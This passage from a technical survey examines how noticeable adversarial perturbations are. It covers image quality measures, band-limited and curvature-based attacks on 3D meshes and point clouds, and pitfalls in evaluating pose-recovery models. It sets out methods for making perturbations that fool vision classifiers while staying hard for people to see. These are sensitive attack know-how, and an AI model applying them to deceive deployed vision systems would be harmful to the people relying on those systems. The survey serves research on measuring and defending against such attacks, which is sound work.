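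Their method modifies existing attacks by penalising the largest change to any single pixel. The penalty is mainly there to stop so many pixel changes from ending up exactly at the limit, which leaves visible speckles. They added it to seven attacks with a limit of 16/255. LPIPS distances fell by 17% on average and the Fréchet distance by 2.5%, while MS-SSIM rose by 2.1%. All nine measures improved for six attacks. For the seventh, eight improved and the Fréchet distance got slightly worse.

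The pixel search used none of the nine measures, so it could not directly exploit their faults. Dai and colleagues did use them to set the strength of the penalty separately for each attack, picking the value that scored best on the same 1,000 photographs they used for the results. Tuning one number leaves far less room to exploit the measures than searching over 150,528 pixel values, but it makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would on new photographs.

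The measures disagree even on which attack damages the pictures most. Of the seven original attacks, five measures rank OPS as the most damaging, while the other four, including LPIPS, rank MDCSMI first. NIQE ranks OPS as the least damaging. Reporting all nine measures makes it harder to pick only the one that supports a preferred conclusion.

Dai and colleagues also argue that comparing attacks at the same pixel limit is misleading. At 16/255, a basic attack scores better than stronger ones on most of the measures, but it fools the tested models only 32% of the time. When the researchers lowered the stronger attacks' limits until their success rates matched the basic attack's, the stronger attacks scored better. This comparison is fairer for someone who needs a given success rate, though errors in the measures still affect it.

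Agreement among nine measures is weaker evidence than it may seem, because several of them rely on trained networks and may share blind spots. Ghildyal and Liu designed their combination of warping and pixel changes only for LPIPS with AlexNet, but it also reversed up to 43% of the correct rankings of LPIPS with VGG and 33% of those of DISTS. *SCOOTER* also found that measures like these poorly predict people's ratings of single altered pictures. Dai and colleagues did not test human viewers, and they name a study with people as the natural next step.

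## Noticeable change on a 3D surface

Researchers have tested many image measures on human viewers. For 3D shapes they have plenty of formulas but very little human data.

A 3D shape classifier usually takes either a point cloud or a mesh as input. A point cloud, such as a laser scanner produces, lists the x, y and z coordinates of points on an object's surface. A mesh also lists which of these points, called vertices, form the corners of each triangle, so it describes a continuous surface that a computer can light and display. Most attacks on meshes move the vertices without changing how they are connected.

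### Why a surface shows what a point cloud hides

Suppose the vertices of a flat patch lie one unit apart, and an attack alternately raises and lowers them by 0.1. If the vertices are plotted as dots, a shift of a tenth of their spacing is easy to miss. On a mesh, the surface between a raised and a lowered vertex tilts by about 11 degrees. The brightness of a matte surface is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the light and the surface's perpendicular, so if the light arrives at 45 degrees, neighbouring triangles can differ in brightness by 50%. If the same rise and fall formed a smooth wave 100 units long, the tilt would never exceed 0.4 degrees, and the brightness would change by less than 1%.

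*Generating Adversarial Surfaces via Band-Limited Perturbations* (Mariani, Cosmo and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that independent shifts can be hidden in a point cloud but stand out immediately on a rendered surface. A finer mesh makes the problem worse, because the same shift tilts a shorter edge more. *3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud* (2021), which attacks meshes directly, reports unexpected deformation on meshes with 32,000 faces. Its weakest perturbations look like wear on a heavily used object, while the strongest usually leave single vertices far off the surface.

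Lou, Jia and colleagues argue in *Hide in Thicket* that changes to point clouds are usually easier to notice than changes to photographs, because a point cloud has no colour to hide them. This does not contradict Mariani and colleagues, who describe hidden shifts smaller than the spacing between points. Lou and colleagues are mainly concerned with outliers, points that have clearly left the object.

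### Distances between point clouds

*Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds Guided by Point-to-Surface Field* (2024) lists three classic ways to limit a perturbation: the length of the displacement, the Chamfer distance and the Hausdorff distance. The Chamfer distance matches each point to the nearest point in the other cloud and averages the squared distances in both directions:

$$D_C(P, P') = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \min_{p' \in P'} \|p - p'\|^2 + \frac{1}{|P'|}\sum_{p' \in P'} \min_{p \in P} \|p' - p\|^2 .$$

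The Hausdorff distance takes the largest of these nearest-point distances, without squaring. Both work even if an attack adds or deletes points.

The table applies them to 1,024 points spread over a sphere of radius 1, roughly 0.1 apart.

| Change | Chamfer | Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|
| One point moves outward by 0.5 | 0.00025 | 0.5 |
| Every point moves in or out by 0.02, at random | 0.0008 | 0.02 |
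| Every point moves outward by 0.02 | 0.0008 | 0.02 |

The Chamfer distance is an average, so a spike half as long as the sphere's radius scores less than a third as much as a faint jitter. The Hausdorff distance is large for the spike, but it would be 0.02 whether one point or all 1,024 had moved by 0.02. Neither distinguishes the last two rows, although one leaves a rough surface and the other a perfect, slightly larger sphere. Both also ignore the direction of small shifts, so sliding a point 0.02 along the surface gives the same distance as pulling it 0.02 off.

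### Band-limited perturbations

Mariani and colleagues attack two kinds of classifier. Pose classifiers predict the posture of a human body, such as standing or taking a wide step. Style classifiers predict whose face a mesh shows, or which family an animal belongs to, regardless of posture. The bodies come from FAUST, which has scans of ten people in ten poses, and SHREC'14, which has 400 scans of 40 people. The faces come from CoMA, which covers 13 people, and the animals are 600 meshes generated with a model called SMAL.

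They keep the deformation smooth by building it from the eigenvectors of the surface's Laplacian, an operation that compares the value at each vertex with a weighted average of its neighbours' values. The eigenvectors are patterns over the surface that the Laplacian only rescales. The eigenvalue is the scaling factor, and it is larger for patterns that vary more rapidly. On a ring of length $2\pi$, the patterns are a constant, one full wave (as a sine and a cosine), two full waves, and so on, with eigenvalues 0, 1, 1, 4, 4, 9, 9 and so on. On a body, the first few patterns vary slowly from one end to the other, and later ones can differ from finger to finger.

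If $X$ holds the original vertex positions, the altered shape is

$$X' = X + \Phi v ,$$

where the columns of $\Phi$ are the first $k$ eigenvectors and $v$ holds $k$ coefficients for each of the three directions. With $k = 40$, the search has to find only 120 numbers, compared with 21,000 coordinates for a mesh of 7,000 vertices. Only the deformation has to be smooth, so the original nose and fingers keep their detail. Mariani and colleagues contrast this with a method that smooths the altered shape itself and often blunts its sharp edges.

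They justify this choice of patterns with a theorem of Aflalo, Brezis and Kimmel. For any function $f$ on the surface, with eigenvectors $\phi_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$,

$$\Big\| f - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \langle \phi_i, f\rangle\, \phi_i \Big\|^2 \le \frac{\|\nabla f\|^2}{\lambda_{k+1}} .$$

The left side is the error from keeping only the first $k$ patterns, and $\|\nabla f\|^2$ is the squared slope of $f$ added up over the surface. No other set of orthogonal patterns can guarantee a smaller error for every $f$. On the ring with $k = 5$, the next eigenvalue is 9. A single wave around the ring has a squared slope equal to its squared size, so the error is at most a ninth of the total, and is in fact zero. For ten waves, the bound is 100/9 of the total, which guarantees nothing, and the first five patterns miss those waves completely.

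The theorem shows that a few patterns represent smooth deformations well. An attack also needs the converse, that a deformation built from those patterns is smooth. This follows from the same mathematics, since such a deformation satisfies $\|\nabla f\|^2 \le \lambda_k \|f\|^2$, which limits its steepness in proportion to its size. Neither result shows that people overlook smooth deformations, which is a separate assumption.

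### Comparing neighbours

The search uses Carlini and Wagner's penalty method, at first with the size of the displacement, $\|\Phi v\|$, as the distance to minimise. In practice, Mariani and colleagues replace this with the change in distances between neighbours:

$$\sum_i \sum_{j \in N(i)} \big( \|X_i - X_j\| - \|X'_i - X'_j\| \big)^2 .$$

On a mesh, the neighbours $N(i)$ of vertex $i$ are the vertices within three edges of it. In a point cloud, the neighbours of point $i$ are the nearest 1% of points.

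Suppose two neighbours are 1 unit apart. Moving both by 0.1 in the same direction gives a squared displacement of $2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.02$, but the distance between them doesn't change. Moving each outward by 0.05 gives a squared displacement of $2 \times 0.05^2 = 0.005$, but the distance between them grows by 0.1. This contributes $0.1^2 = 0.01$ for each ordering of the pair, or 0.02 in total. The two measures therefore rank the changes in opposite orders.

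Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *MeshAdv*, use a third option. Their attack alters a mesh so that an ordinary image classifier mislabels a rendered picture of it, and it penalises differences between the displacements of connected vertices:

$$\sum_i \sum_{j \in N(i)} \| \Delta v_i - \Delta v_j \|^2 ,$$

where $\Delta v_i$ is the displacement of vertex $i$. They call this a Laplacian loss. The table compares all three measures on the same two points.

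| Change to two points 1 unit apart | Squared displacement | Neighbour distance | Laplacian loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both move 0.1 in the same direction | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Each moves 0.05 outward | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| One moves 0.1 at right angles to the line between them | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.02 |
| The pair turns by 90 degrees about its midpoint | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The third row shows a weakness of neighbour distance. If a vertex on a flat patch moves 0.1 straight out of the surface, its distance to a neighbour grows only from 1 to about 1.005, so the move incurs almost no penalty. Yet such moves are noticeable under light. The limit on $k$ compensates by excluding isolated bumps.

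A student project gives some evidence that the limit is needed. Ben-Shlomo and Men (2021), in *Generating Band-Limited Adversarial Surfaces Using Neural Networks*, trained one network to output the coefficients $v$ and another to output vertex displacements directly, and tried several distance terms with each. The second network's shapes looked unnatural, which they attribute to the lack of a smoothness constraint. (The attack itself worked mainly on the training shapes and did not generalise to new ones.)

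In the last row, neighbour distance is zero because turning an object does not change its shape. A search can exploit this. The one used by Mariani and colleagues occasionally moved the whole shape through space, which was enough to fool a classifier sensitive to position. They added a penalty that keeps the shape's centre near its original position. The penalty does not prevent turns about the centre, but their classifiers had trained on randomly rotated shapes and were probably less sensitive to turns.

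The Laplacian loss has the opposite problem, because it is high for a rotation that leaves the shape intact. When an arm swings, neighbour distance changes only around the shoulder, but the Laplacian loss rises along the whole arm.

### What the limit on k achieves

In one attack on a pose classifier, Mariani and colleagues varied $k$ and kept the target pose fixed. The attack failed at $k = 10$ and succeeded at larger values, but the change became more noticeable as $k$ rose from 50 to 100, distorting the head and lengthening the fingers. They chose $k = 40$ after testing a range of values on the faces and animals.

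These tests measure noticeability by curvature distortion, which is the average absolute change in mean curvature over all vertices. At each point, a surface bends most in one direction and least in the direction at right angles to it. The curvature in each direction is one divided by the radius of the best-fitting circle, and the mean curvature is the average of the two. For example, a cylinder of radius 2 has a curvature of 0.5 around it and 0 along it, so its mean curvature is 0.25.

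Increasing $k$ raised the curvature distortion but reduced the average displacement. A jagged perturbation can fool the classifier by moving a few vertices, whereas a smooth one has to move many. The table shows the same pattern for two attacks designed to produce a chosen wrong label: the band-limited attack and one that moves each vertex independently.

| Task | Attack | Success | Average displacement | Curvature distortion |
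|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body pose (FAUST) | independent | 63.8% | 0.043 | 21.6 |
| Body pose (FAUST) | band-limited | 100% | 0.062 | 3.05 |
| Identity from face (CoMA) | independent | 89% | 0.0031 | 9.95 |
| Identity from face (CoMA) | band-limited | 94% | 0.0085 | 3.30 |
| Animal family (SMAL) | independent | 100% | 0.015 | 5.05 |
| Animal family (SMAL) | band-limited | 100% | 0.036 | 2.51 |

The band-limited attack moves vertices 1.4 to 2.8 times as far as the attack it replaces, but changes curvature only a half to a seventh as much. It is therefore much less noticeable if curvature predicts what people notice, but more noticeable if displacement does. Mariani and colleagues did not test viewers, so we can judge between the two measures only from their pictures, where the independent vertex shifts appear as jitter, and from the argument about shading.

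The comparison also favours their method by construction. Applying the Laplacian to a surface's coordinates gives its mean curvature (up to a constant factor), and applying it to one of the patterns multiplies that pattern by its eigenvalue. Excluding the patterns with large eigenvalues therefore comes close to limiting the change in curvature directly, so a low curvature distortion mostly confirms that the limit worked.

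The displacements are fairly large. Mariani and colleagues rescale the shapes to a surface area of 1. If the reported displacements are in those units, 0.062 corresponds to roughly 8 cm on an adult with 1.8 square metres of skin, which anyone could see beside the original. The researchers accept that a change may be noticeable next to a known original, and ask readers to judge each altered shape on its own, since bodies are expected to move. In the terms used earlier, they claim that the shapes look unsuspicious when seen alone, but they support this with measures that compare each shape with its original.

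They also made a version of the attack that accepts any wrong label. It moves every vertex a small step in the direction that increases the classifier's loss, keeps only the part of the deformation that the first $k$ patterns can represent, and then shortens any displacement longer than three typical edge lengths. Its curvature distortion on body poses was 10.34, over three times that of the other version. The final shortening may contribute, because it treats each vertex separately and can put back some of the roughness that the previous step removed.

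Training the classifiers on the altered shapes made them harder to fool, and the attacks that still succeeded were generally less subtle. On the animals, the attack success rate fell to 87.5% and the curvature distortion rose from 2.51 to 6.21. As with images, how noticeable a perturbation has to be depends partly on the classifier it targets.

Smoothness does not guarantee a natural shape either. Mariani and colleagues show two failures where a smooth deformation looks wrong. They also say the method can't be used as it stands on rigid objects, such as the furniture and aircraft in common 3D collections. A slight bend that looks normal in a horse's leg would look odd in a table leg.

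*SAGA* (2022) similarly limits the perturbation to slowly varying patterns, but it attacks a network that compresses a mesh and rebuilds it. Like Mariani and colleagues, it adds a separate term to keep the altered mesh close to the original. The network rebuilt slightly altered animals as different animals, and a classifier gave 67% of the rebuilt shapes the attacker's chosen label.

### One perturbation for many shapes

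An attacker can add a single pixel pattern to thousands of photographs, but vertex displacements designed for one horse don't fit another horse in a different pose. Rampini, Pestarini and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Spectral Adversarial Attacks for Deformable Shapes*, therefore perturb the Laplacian's eigenvalues, which stay the same when a surface bends without stretching. They look for one list of percentage changes $\rho$ to the eigenvalues, together with a smooth deformation of each shape that produces those changes:

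$$\min_{\rho,\, \alpha_i} \sum_i \big\| \sigma(X_i)(1+\rho) - \sigma(X_i + \Phi_i \alpha_i) \big\|^2 + c \cdot A(X_i, \alpha_i) .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the list of the first 60 eigenvalues, $\Phi_i$ holds the first 20 eigenvectors of shape $i$, $\alpha_i$ holds the coefficients of its deformation, and $A$ is the misclassification penalty, weighted by $c$.

On the animals, the shared perturbation fooled a mesh classifier every time. Its curvature distortion was 2.49, about the same as the 2.51 that Mariani and colleagues reached with a separate perturbation for each shape, but its average displacement was larger, at 0.090 compared with 0.036. On faces not used in the search, the perturbation fooled a point-cloud classifier in 80.8% of cases and the mesh classifier in 49.2%.

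Rampini and colleagues argue that minimising this objective implicitly keeps the deformation small, because small changes in a surface produce small changes in its eigenvalues. But they acknowledge that an obvious change can leave the eigenvalues the same, as when a figure raises an arm without stretching the surface.

The objective also fails to penalise a large $\rho$. For a single shape, every deformation has some $\rho$ that makes the first term zero. With several shapes, that term penalises only differences in how their eigenvalues change. The deformations probably stay moderate because of the smooth patterns, the starting point of the search, and a misclassification penalty that stops falling once the classifier is wrong by a set margin.

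They found the same trade-off between curvature and displacement as Mariani and colleagues did, and concluded that average displacement is probably a poor measure of noticeability for deformable shapes. They argue that people usually find local deformations more disturbing than widespread ones. This is plausible, and the shading example supports it, but they did not test it on people.

Mariani and colleagues suspect that the opposite may hold for images, where a smooth colour gradient may be easier to spot than noise. But in the macaw experiment described earlier, people noticed fine noise at about a quarter of the strength at which they noticed a uniform shift, which suggests that noise is easier to spot.

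### Sliding along the surface and hiding in detail

Rigid objects need other methods. *Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) restricts each point to the plane that touches the surface there, so that points slide along the object rather than away from it. On a sphere of radius 1, a slide of 0.1 takes a point only 0.005 off the surface. On a flat patch, sliding doesn't change the shape at all, so any effect on the classifier comes from how the points sample the surface. The restriction works less well at sharp edges, where the plane soon leaves the object. The 2024 point-to-surface method has the same aim, but it lets points move off the surface and then repeatedly drags them back.

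Lou and colleagues instead allow the shape to change but hide the change in complicated regions, much as image attacks hide noise in texture. For each point $p$ with neighbours $q$ and surface perpendicular $n_p$, they estimate local curvature by averaging

$$\left| \left\langle \frac{q-p}{\|q-p\|},\; n_p \right\rangle \right|$$

over the neighbours, which gives 0 on a flat patch. The standard deviation of this value in a neighbourhood measures how complicated the surface is there. Their attack, HiT-ADV, picks centres where this standard deviation and the influence on the classifier are both high, and spreads each push smoothly over the surrounding points.

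The comparison covered ten attacks, each adjusted to succeed at least 96% of the time. The table shows five of them against PointNet, a standard point-cloud classifier, on a collection of everyday objects. Lower values are meant to indicate less noticeable changes.

| Attack | Change in curvature variation | Unevenness of point spacing | Distance to nearest neighbours (× 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
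| Independent shifts (3D-ADV) | 0.95 | 0.297 | 0.736 |
| Independent shifts, penalised for isolated points (KNN) | 2.31 | 0.370 | 0.608 |
| Sliding along the surface (SI-ADV) | 1.46 | 0.306 | 1.598 |
| Matching Gaussian curvature (ε-ISO) | 2.25 | 0.305 | 0.795 |
| Hiding in complicated regions (HiT-ADV) | 0.47 | 0.288 | 0.745 |

HiT-ADV is clearly best only in the first column, which measures the same standard deviation that the attack uses to choose where to perturb the surface. The KNN attack is best in the last column, which measures something close to the penalty it minimises. Each method does best on the measure most like its own objective, so we can't tell from the table which one hides changes best. Lou and colleagues suggest that people are less sensitive to changes in complicated regions, but they present this as an intuition and illustrate it with pictures.

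Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification*, blame visible changes on update rules that treat all points alike. They give each point its own step size, and in a second attack they move only groups of points that they expect to affect the classifier strongly without viewers noticing much. *PWAVEP* (2026), which removes such perturbations, describes the same shift from methods borrowed from images to methods based on geometry. The borrowed methods often left conspicuous outliers.

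*Topo-ADV* (2026) changes a shape's topology, meaning features such as holes and separate pieces. It scores the results by curvature variation and how evenly the points are spaced, and treats very even spacing as a sign that the change is subtle overall. This is weak evidence, since the points on a deep dent can also be evenly spaced.

### Gaussian curvature and the stretched sheet

Miao, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, offer a theorem in support of their measure. They want the altered surface to be nearly isometric to the original, which means that every curve drawn on it should keep nearly the same length. Since this is hard to enforce directly, they penalise changes in Gaussian curvature, the product of the two curvatures whose average is the mean curvature. At a mesh vertex $v$ it is

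$$K(v) = \frac{2\pi - \sum_i \theta_i}{A} ,$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the angles of the triangles that meet at $v$ and $A$ is the surrounding area. On a flat patch the angles add up to $2\pi$, or 360 degrees, so $K$ is 0. At the corner of a cube, three right angles add up to only 270 degrees, so $K$ is positive.

Their theorem states that if the Gaussian curvature changes by less than $\epsilon$ at every point, the two surfaces are $\epsilon$-isometric. But stretching a flat sheet to twice its length and width leaves its Gaussian curvature at zero, so the condition holds for every positive $\epsilon$ even though every curve on the sheet doubles in length.

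The theorem survives this test only because of how Miao and colleagues define $\epsilon$-isometric. A curve $C$ of length $s(C)$ must become a curve $\tilde C$ with

$$(1 - n\epsilon)\, s(C) < s(\tilde C) < (1 + n\epsilon)\, s(C)$$

for some constant $n$, and the definition doesn't limit $n$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, choosing $n = 200$ allows any length up to three times the original, which includes the doubled sheet. Almost any deformation with limited stretching qualifies in this way, so the theorem guarantees very little. If $n$ had to be fixed in advance, the theorem would be false. With $n = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, lengths could change by at most 1%, but the sheet's lengths have changed by 100%.

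The proof wrongly describes both surfaces with the same polar coordinates, one of which is the distance along the surface from a central point. This assumes that the deformation preserves those distances, which is part of what the proof is supposed to show. In the stretched sheet, a point at distance 1 from the centre moves to distance 2.

Even a true isometry can be easy to notice. Folding a sheet of paper into a fan doesn't stretch it, and its Gaussian curvature stays zero, but the fan is easy to tell from the flat sheet. Mean curvature does change at the folds. Miao and colleagues nevertheless report, based on example pictures, that penalising changes in mean curvature gave less natural shapes than penalising changes in Gaussian curvature.

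Their attack can still work well because it adds two other terms, one that keeps each vertex near the centre of its neighbours and one based on edge lengths, which probably discourages stretching. Against PointNet, it succeeded on 98.45% of objects with a Chamfer distance of 0.0031, compared with 88.10% and 0.0054 for the earlier attack on meshes. The change in Gaussian curvature was also twelve times smaller, but the attack minimises that quantity directly. Lou and colleagues found that the same method did much worse than HiT-ADV on curvature variation, and they criticise its shapes for lost detail and stray points.

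### What people have judged

Xiao and colleagues showed rendered pictures of their altered objects to 49 participants and collected 3,820 answers. Participants saw each picture for two seconds, then chose between the object's true class and the attack's target class. They chose the true class in 99.29% of trials.

This figure measures correct recognition. It shows that the perturbations preserve the label, but not that they are invisible, although the paper's introduction cites the study as evidence that they are negligible to human perception. People choosing between "aeroplane" and "bicycle" would still correctly label an aeroplane with a badly dented wing, even if they noticed the dent. Measuring detection would have required showing unaltered objects as well and asking whether each object had been changed.

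*As-Plausible-As-Possible* (2023), a paper on shape editing rather than attacks, is relevant to neighbour distances. It asked 47 people to compare pairs of deformed meshes. One mesh in each pair came from a standard as-rigid-as-possible method, which tries to preserve local shape much as Mariani and colleagues' measure does, and the other came from a method guided by a network that had learned what pictures normally look like. People preferred the second, so keeping a shape locally rigid is evidently not enough to make a deformation look right. The study doesn't show which deformation they would have noticed, because they were choosing the better of two visible ones.

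A detection study would also have to vary the lighting and the viewpoint, which matter less for a photograph. Under grazing light, 80 degrees from the perpendicular, some triangles in the bumpy patch described earlier would be twice as bright as normal and others completely dark. Even the smooth wave would change the brightness by almost 4%, compared with 0.6% under light at 45 degrees. A test that shows each shape from one side under one lamp could miss a perturbation that people would see as soon as they turned the object.

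## Noticeable change when the task is to recover pose

Most of the measures described so far come from work on classifiers, where many small changes in geometry leave the correct answer the same. Turning a photographed cat by three degrees, for example, changes its pose but not its label. Some pose estimators mark the joints of a human body in a photograph, and some reconstruct the body's whole surface. Others work out where an object is and how it is turned relative to the camera, or where the camera is in a room. Their output is a list of coordinates and angles, so almost any movement of the subject changes the correct answer.

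### When the correct answer moves

The difficulty this creates follows in five steps:

1. A measure used for classification can forgive small geometric changes, because they leave the label alone. The neighbour distance from the previous section is zero for any rotation of a whole shape.
2. When the task is to recover pose, the same change alters the correct answer.
3. People overlook some of these changes, especially when they don't have the original.
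4. An unnoticed change can therefore alter the correct answer. If researchers compare the output with the old pose, a program that reports the new pose accurately appears to be wrong.
5. Researchers therefore have to compare the output with the new pose, or use a measure that rules out changes to the pose.

Suppose an attack turns a mug from 30 to 33 degrees. One program estimates 33 degrees and another still estimates 30. Measured against the old pose, the first program has an error of 3 degrees and the second has an error of zero, even though the first estimate is the correct one.

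An attack that maximises the error against the old pose while minimising neighbour distance could turn the mug by 180 degrees without penalty. A program that recovered the new pose perfectly would then be given the largest possible error.

How much the mistake matters depends on how far the correct answer has moved. Let $T(x)$ be the true pose for input $x$, and $f(x)$ the program's output. By the triangle inequality,

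$$\Big|\, \|f(x') - T(x)\| - \|f(x') - T(x')\| \,\Big| \le \|T(x') - T(x)\| .$$

If the true joints have moved by 3 mm and the reported error is 100 mm, the real error is between 97 and 103 mm, so the movement barely matters. If the joints have moved by 80 mm, the real error could be anywhere from 20 to 180 mm, and we learn very little from the reported error.

The new pose is easy to find in a computer-generated scene because the scene file contains it. Editing a photograph doesn't move the physical object, so the correct pose is the one the edited picture shows, and people would have to mark it. It also matters whether the program reports the pose of an object or of the camera. Turning one chair in a furnished room changes the chair's pose but not the camera's position in the room, so an attack on a camera-pose program could turn the chair freely.

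### A wide step labelled "standing"

One of the band-limited attacks by Mariani and colleagues slightly deforms a body in a wide step, and the classifier then labels it "standing". They describe an altered shape as a minimally deformed version of the original, which may include a slight change in pose. Such a change does not undermine their result as long as the body is still in a wide step. They say a human observer would clearly see the original pose in such shapes, but they did not test this.

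If the target had been a program that recovers joint positions, the result would be much harder to interpret. The average displacement in Mariani and colleagues' attacks on body poses was roughly 8 cm, which is more than the typical error of a program for 3D joints (about 6 cm in one test described below). A program could follow the altered body perfectly and still appear to have failed. The joints may have moved less than the skin, since a bulging stomach moves many vertices and no joints, but this would need to be checked. Mariani and colleagues leave tasks with numerical answers to future work.

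Even the correct label for a pose can change when the pose changes slightly. If a convention calls a step "wide" when the legs are more than 40 degrees apart, closing them from 41 to 39 degrees changes the label, and hardly anyone would notice. The body collection has only ten poses, which are probably too distinct for this to explain the attack's success.

### Changes that a model misses

The program that still outputs 30 degrees makes a mistake that researchers have studied in classifiers. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call an altered input an invariance-based adversarial example if its correct label has changed but the model's output has not. An oracle, such as a human judge, determines the correct label. Their definition of the more familiar kind of adversarial example also compares the model's output with the oracle's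 label for the altered input rather than the original.

They demonstrated the effect with a network that can run backwards. It turns a photograph into 1,000 class scores and many other numbers that don't affect its answer. They combined the scores from one photograph with the other numbers from a second photograph, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph but produced exactly the scores of the first. The network got 29.5% of ImageNet photographs wrong, close to the 28.7% for VGG19, a standard network.

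Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that oracle-based definitions are hard to use because somebody has to consult the oracle. The usual definition avoids this by requiring only that the model's answer changes and that the perturbation's norm stays below $\epsilon$. It assumes that every perturbation within this limit preserves the correct label. The norm limit thus serves as the other option listed above, a measure that rules out changes to the truth.

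They showed that the assumption fails for handwritten digits at commonly used limits. For each digit, their attack found the closest training image of a different digit, after small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it. An attempt succeeded if more than 70% of the people asked agreed on a new label. With changes of up to 0.3 of the brightness range, 21% of attempts succeeded. At 0.4, 37% succeeded, or 88% when a person made the changes by hand.

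One defended classifier was proven to keep the correct original label for 87% of the test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the handmade images it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof was sound, but the classifier kept its original label on images that people now labelled differently. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports more generally that classifiers trained to resist changes within a norm are more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones.

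A change of 0.4 is 102 grey levels, which anyone can see, and invariance-based examples for classifiers are usually visible. In pose recovery, such examples can easily be invisible, because few viewers would notice that a mug had turned by 3 degrees.

Tramèr and colleagues also describe a distance that would separate changes that preserve the correct answer from changes that alter it. They call a distance aligned if every input with the same correct answer as $x$ is closer to $x$ than any input with a different answer. Building such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because anyone who had one could store a labelled example of each class and correctly label every new input by copying the label of the nearest example.

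For pose, the requirement also conflicts with noticeability. An image of a mug at 30 degrees in daylight would have to be closer to an image of the same mug at 30 degrees by candlelight than to one at 30.001 degrees in daylight. People can see the change in lighting but not the 0.001-degree turn, so a distance that is aligned in this sense can't also measure what people notice. A usable test for pose needs a tolerance, such as 5 mm or 1 degree, below which changes in the true pose don't count.

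### How far a pixel limit lets the pose move

Limits on pixel norms allow very little geometric change, which is usually a fault but helps when the task is to recover pose. If a sharp edge between black and white moves sideways by a sixteenth of a pixel, the pixels along the edge change by about 16 levels out of 255. An L∞ limit of 16/255 therefore stops such an edge from moving any further.

Suppose the object is 20 cm wide and 1 metre from a camera whose focal length is 600 pixels. One pixel then covers 1.7 mm at the object, so the limit of a sixteenth of a pixel allows a sideways movement of about 0.1 mm. The object is 120 pixels wide, and shifting its two edges by a sixteenth of a pixel in opposite directions corresponds to moving it about 1 mm towards or away from the camera. These changes in the true pose are negligible compared with the error that a common test for object pose tolerates,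 which is 10% of the object's diameter, or 20 mm here.

The protection weakens as contrast falls. Under the same limit, an edge with a contrast of 64 levels can move by a quarter of a pixel, but an edge with a contrast of 16 levels can move any distance. A grey box on a floor of nearly the same grey could therefore move all the way across the picture.

### Pixels or scene parameters

In *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017) placed a renderer, a program that draws a 3D scene, in front of a classifier. They searched for changes to the scene, rather than to the picture, that made the classifier err. They considered measuring these changes either in the rendered picture or in the scene's parameters.

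Scene parameters have incompatible units. A colour value runs from 0 to 255, a position has no upper limit, and an angle repeats after 360 degrees, so no common threshold suggests itself. They chose pixels, which also allowed a direct comparison with ordinary attacks. Their measure is the root-mean-square length of the colour change per pixel:

$$p = \Big(\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{w,h} \|\Delta y_{w,h}\|_2^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

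where $W$ and $H$ are the picture's width and height and $\Delta y_{w,h}$ is the change to the three colour values of one pixel.

Rotation and translation can share a unit if both are expressed as movement of the object's surface. Turning a 20 cm object by 3 degrees about its centre moves its outermost points by about 5 mm, which is comparable with a 5 mm shift. Lighting can't be measured this way because changing it doesn't move the surface. Dividing every parameter's change by its just-noticeable difference (JND) would put them all on one scale, but the JNDs would have to come from experiments with people and would vary from scene to scene.

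Because rendering is continuous, small changes in the scene make small changes in the picture. Zeng and colleagues argue that continuity also guarantees the converse, that a small change in the picture means small changes in the scene, but it doesn't. No pixels change when a plain billiard ball turns by 90 degrees, or when an isolated object's size and distance from the camera both double. In such cases the pose changes a great deal, but the picture contains no information about the change. A fair test would accept every pose that produces the same picture.

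The table shows their results for 233 rendered objects. The change is their measure converted to levels out of 255 per colour value.

| What the attack alters | AlexNet fooled | Change | ResNet-34 fooled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100% | 0.8 | 99.6% | 0.8 |
| Directions the surface faces | 89.3% | 1.6 | 88.4% | 1.4 |
| Lighting | 29.6% | 3.8 | 14.2% | 4.3 |
| Material | 18.9% | 3.8 | 3.4% | 8.1 |
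| All three scene properties | 94.4% | 2.7 | 94.8% | 2.4 |

By the pixel measure, changes to the lighting are about five times as noticeable as pixel noise. The measure probably overstates how noticeable the lighting changes are, because viewers in the macaw experiment found a smooth shift much harder to notice than fine noise, and a change of lighting is closer to a smooth shift. Zeng and colleagues did not ask viewers how noticeable the changes were.

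They also looked for scene changes that would reproduce the pixel noise. For AlexNet, the closest scenes they found kept the wrong label in only 8 cases, and the original label returned in most of the others. This suggests that the noise doesn't correspond to any real movement of the object, although a better renderer or search might have found a match.

With a more realistic renderer, the attack could alter 14 parameters: five for lighting, and three each for the object's colour, position and rotation. It fooled AlexNet on only 14 of 102 pictures, compared with 99 for pixel changes. The correct answer was the object's class, so the attack could change all 14 parameters without changing that answer. A pose program outputs position and rotation, so an attack on a pose program should alter only lighting and colour. This restriction is easy to apply to scene parameters, but a pixel norm can't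 separate changes in rotation from changes in colour.

Zeng and colleagues attacked a program that answers questions about pictures of simple objects. Many of the questions involve colour, and the attack often succeeded mainly by recolouring the object being asked about. They acknowledge that this could change the correct answer, but say that their penalty on pixel changes prevented it, which they checked by looking at the pictures.

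### Body joints over time

Change can also be measured in recorded motion. A skeleton recording lists the position of each joint in every frame, and viewers judge the movement as well as the individual poses. SMART, an attack on programs that recognise actions from these recordings, therefore accounts for bone lengths and acceleration as well as joint positions.

The table shows why positions alone are not enough. It compares three changes to a wrist at the end of a 25 cm forearm, recorded at 30 frames per second.

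| Change to the wrist | Largest displacement | Change in forearm length | Largest added acceleration | Change in elbow angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
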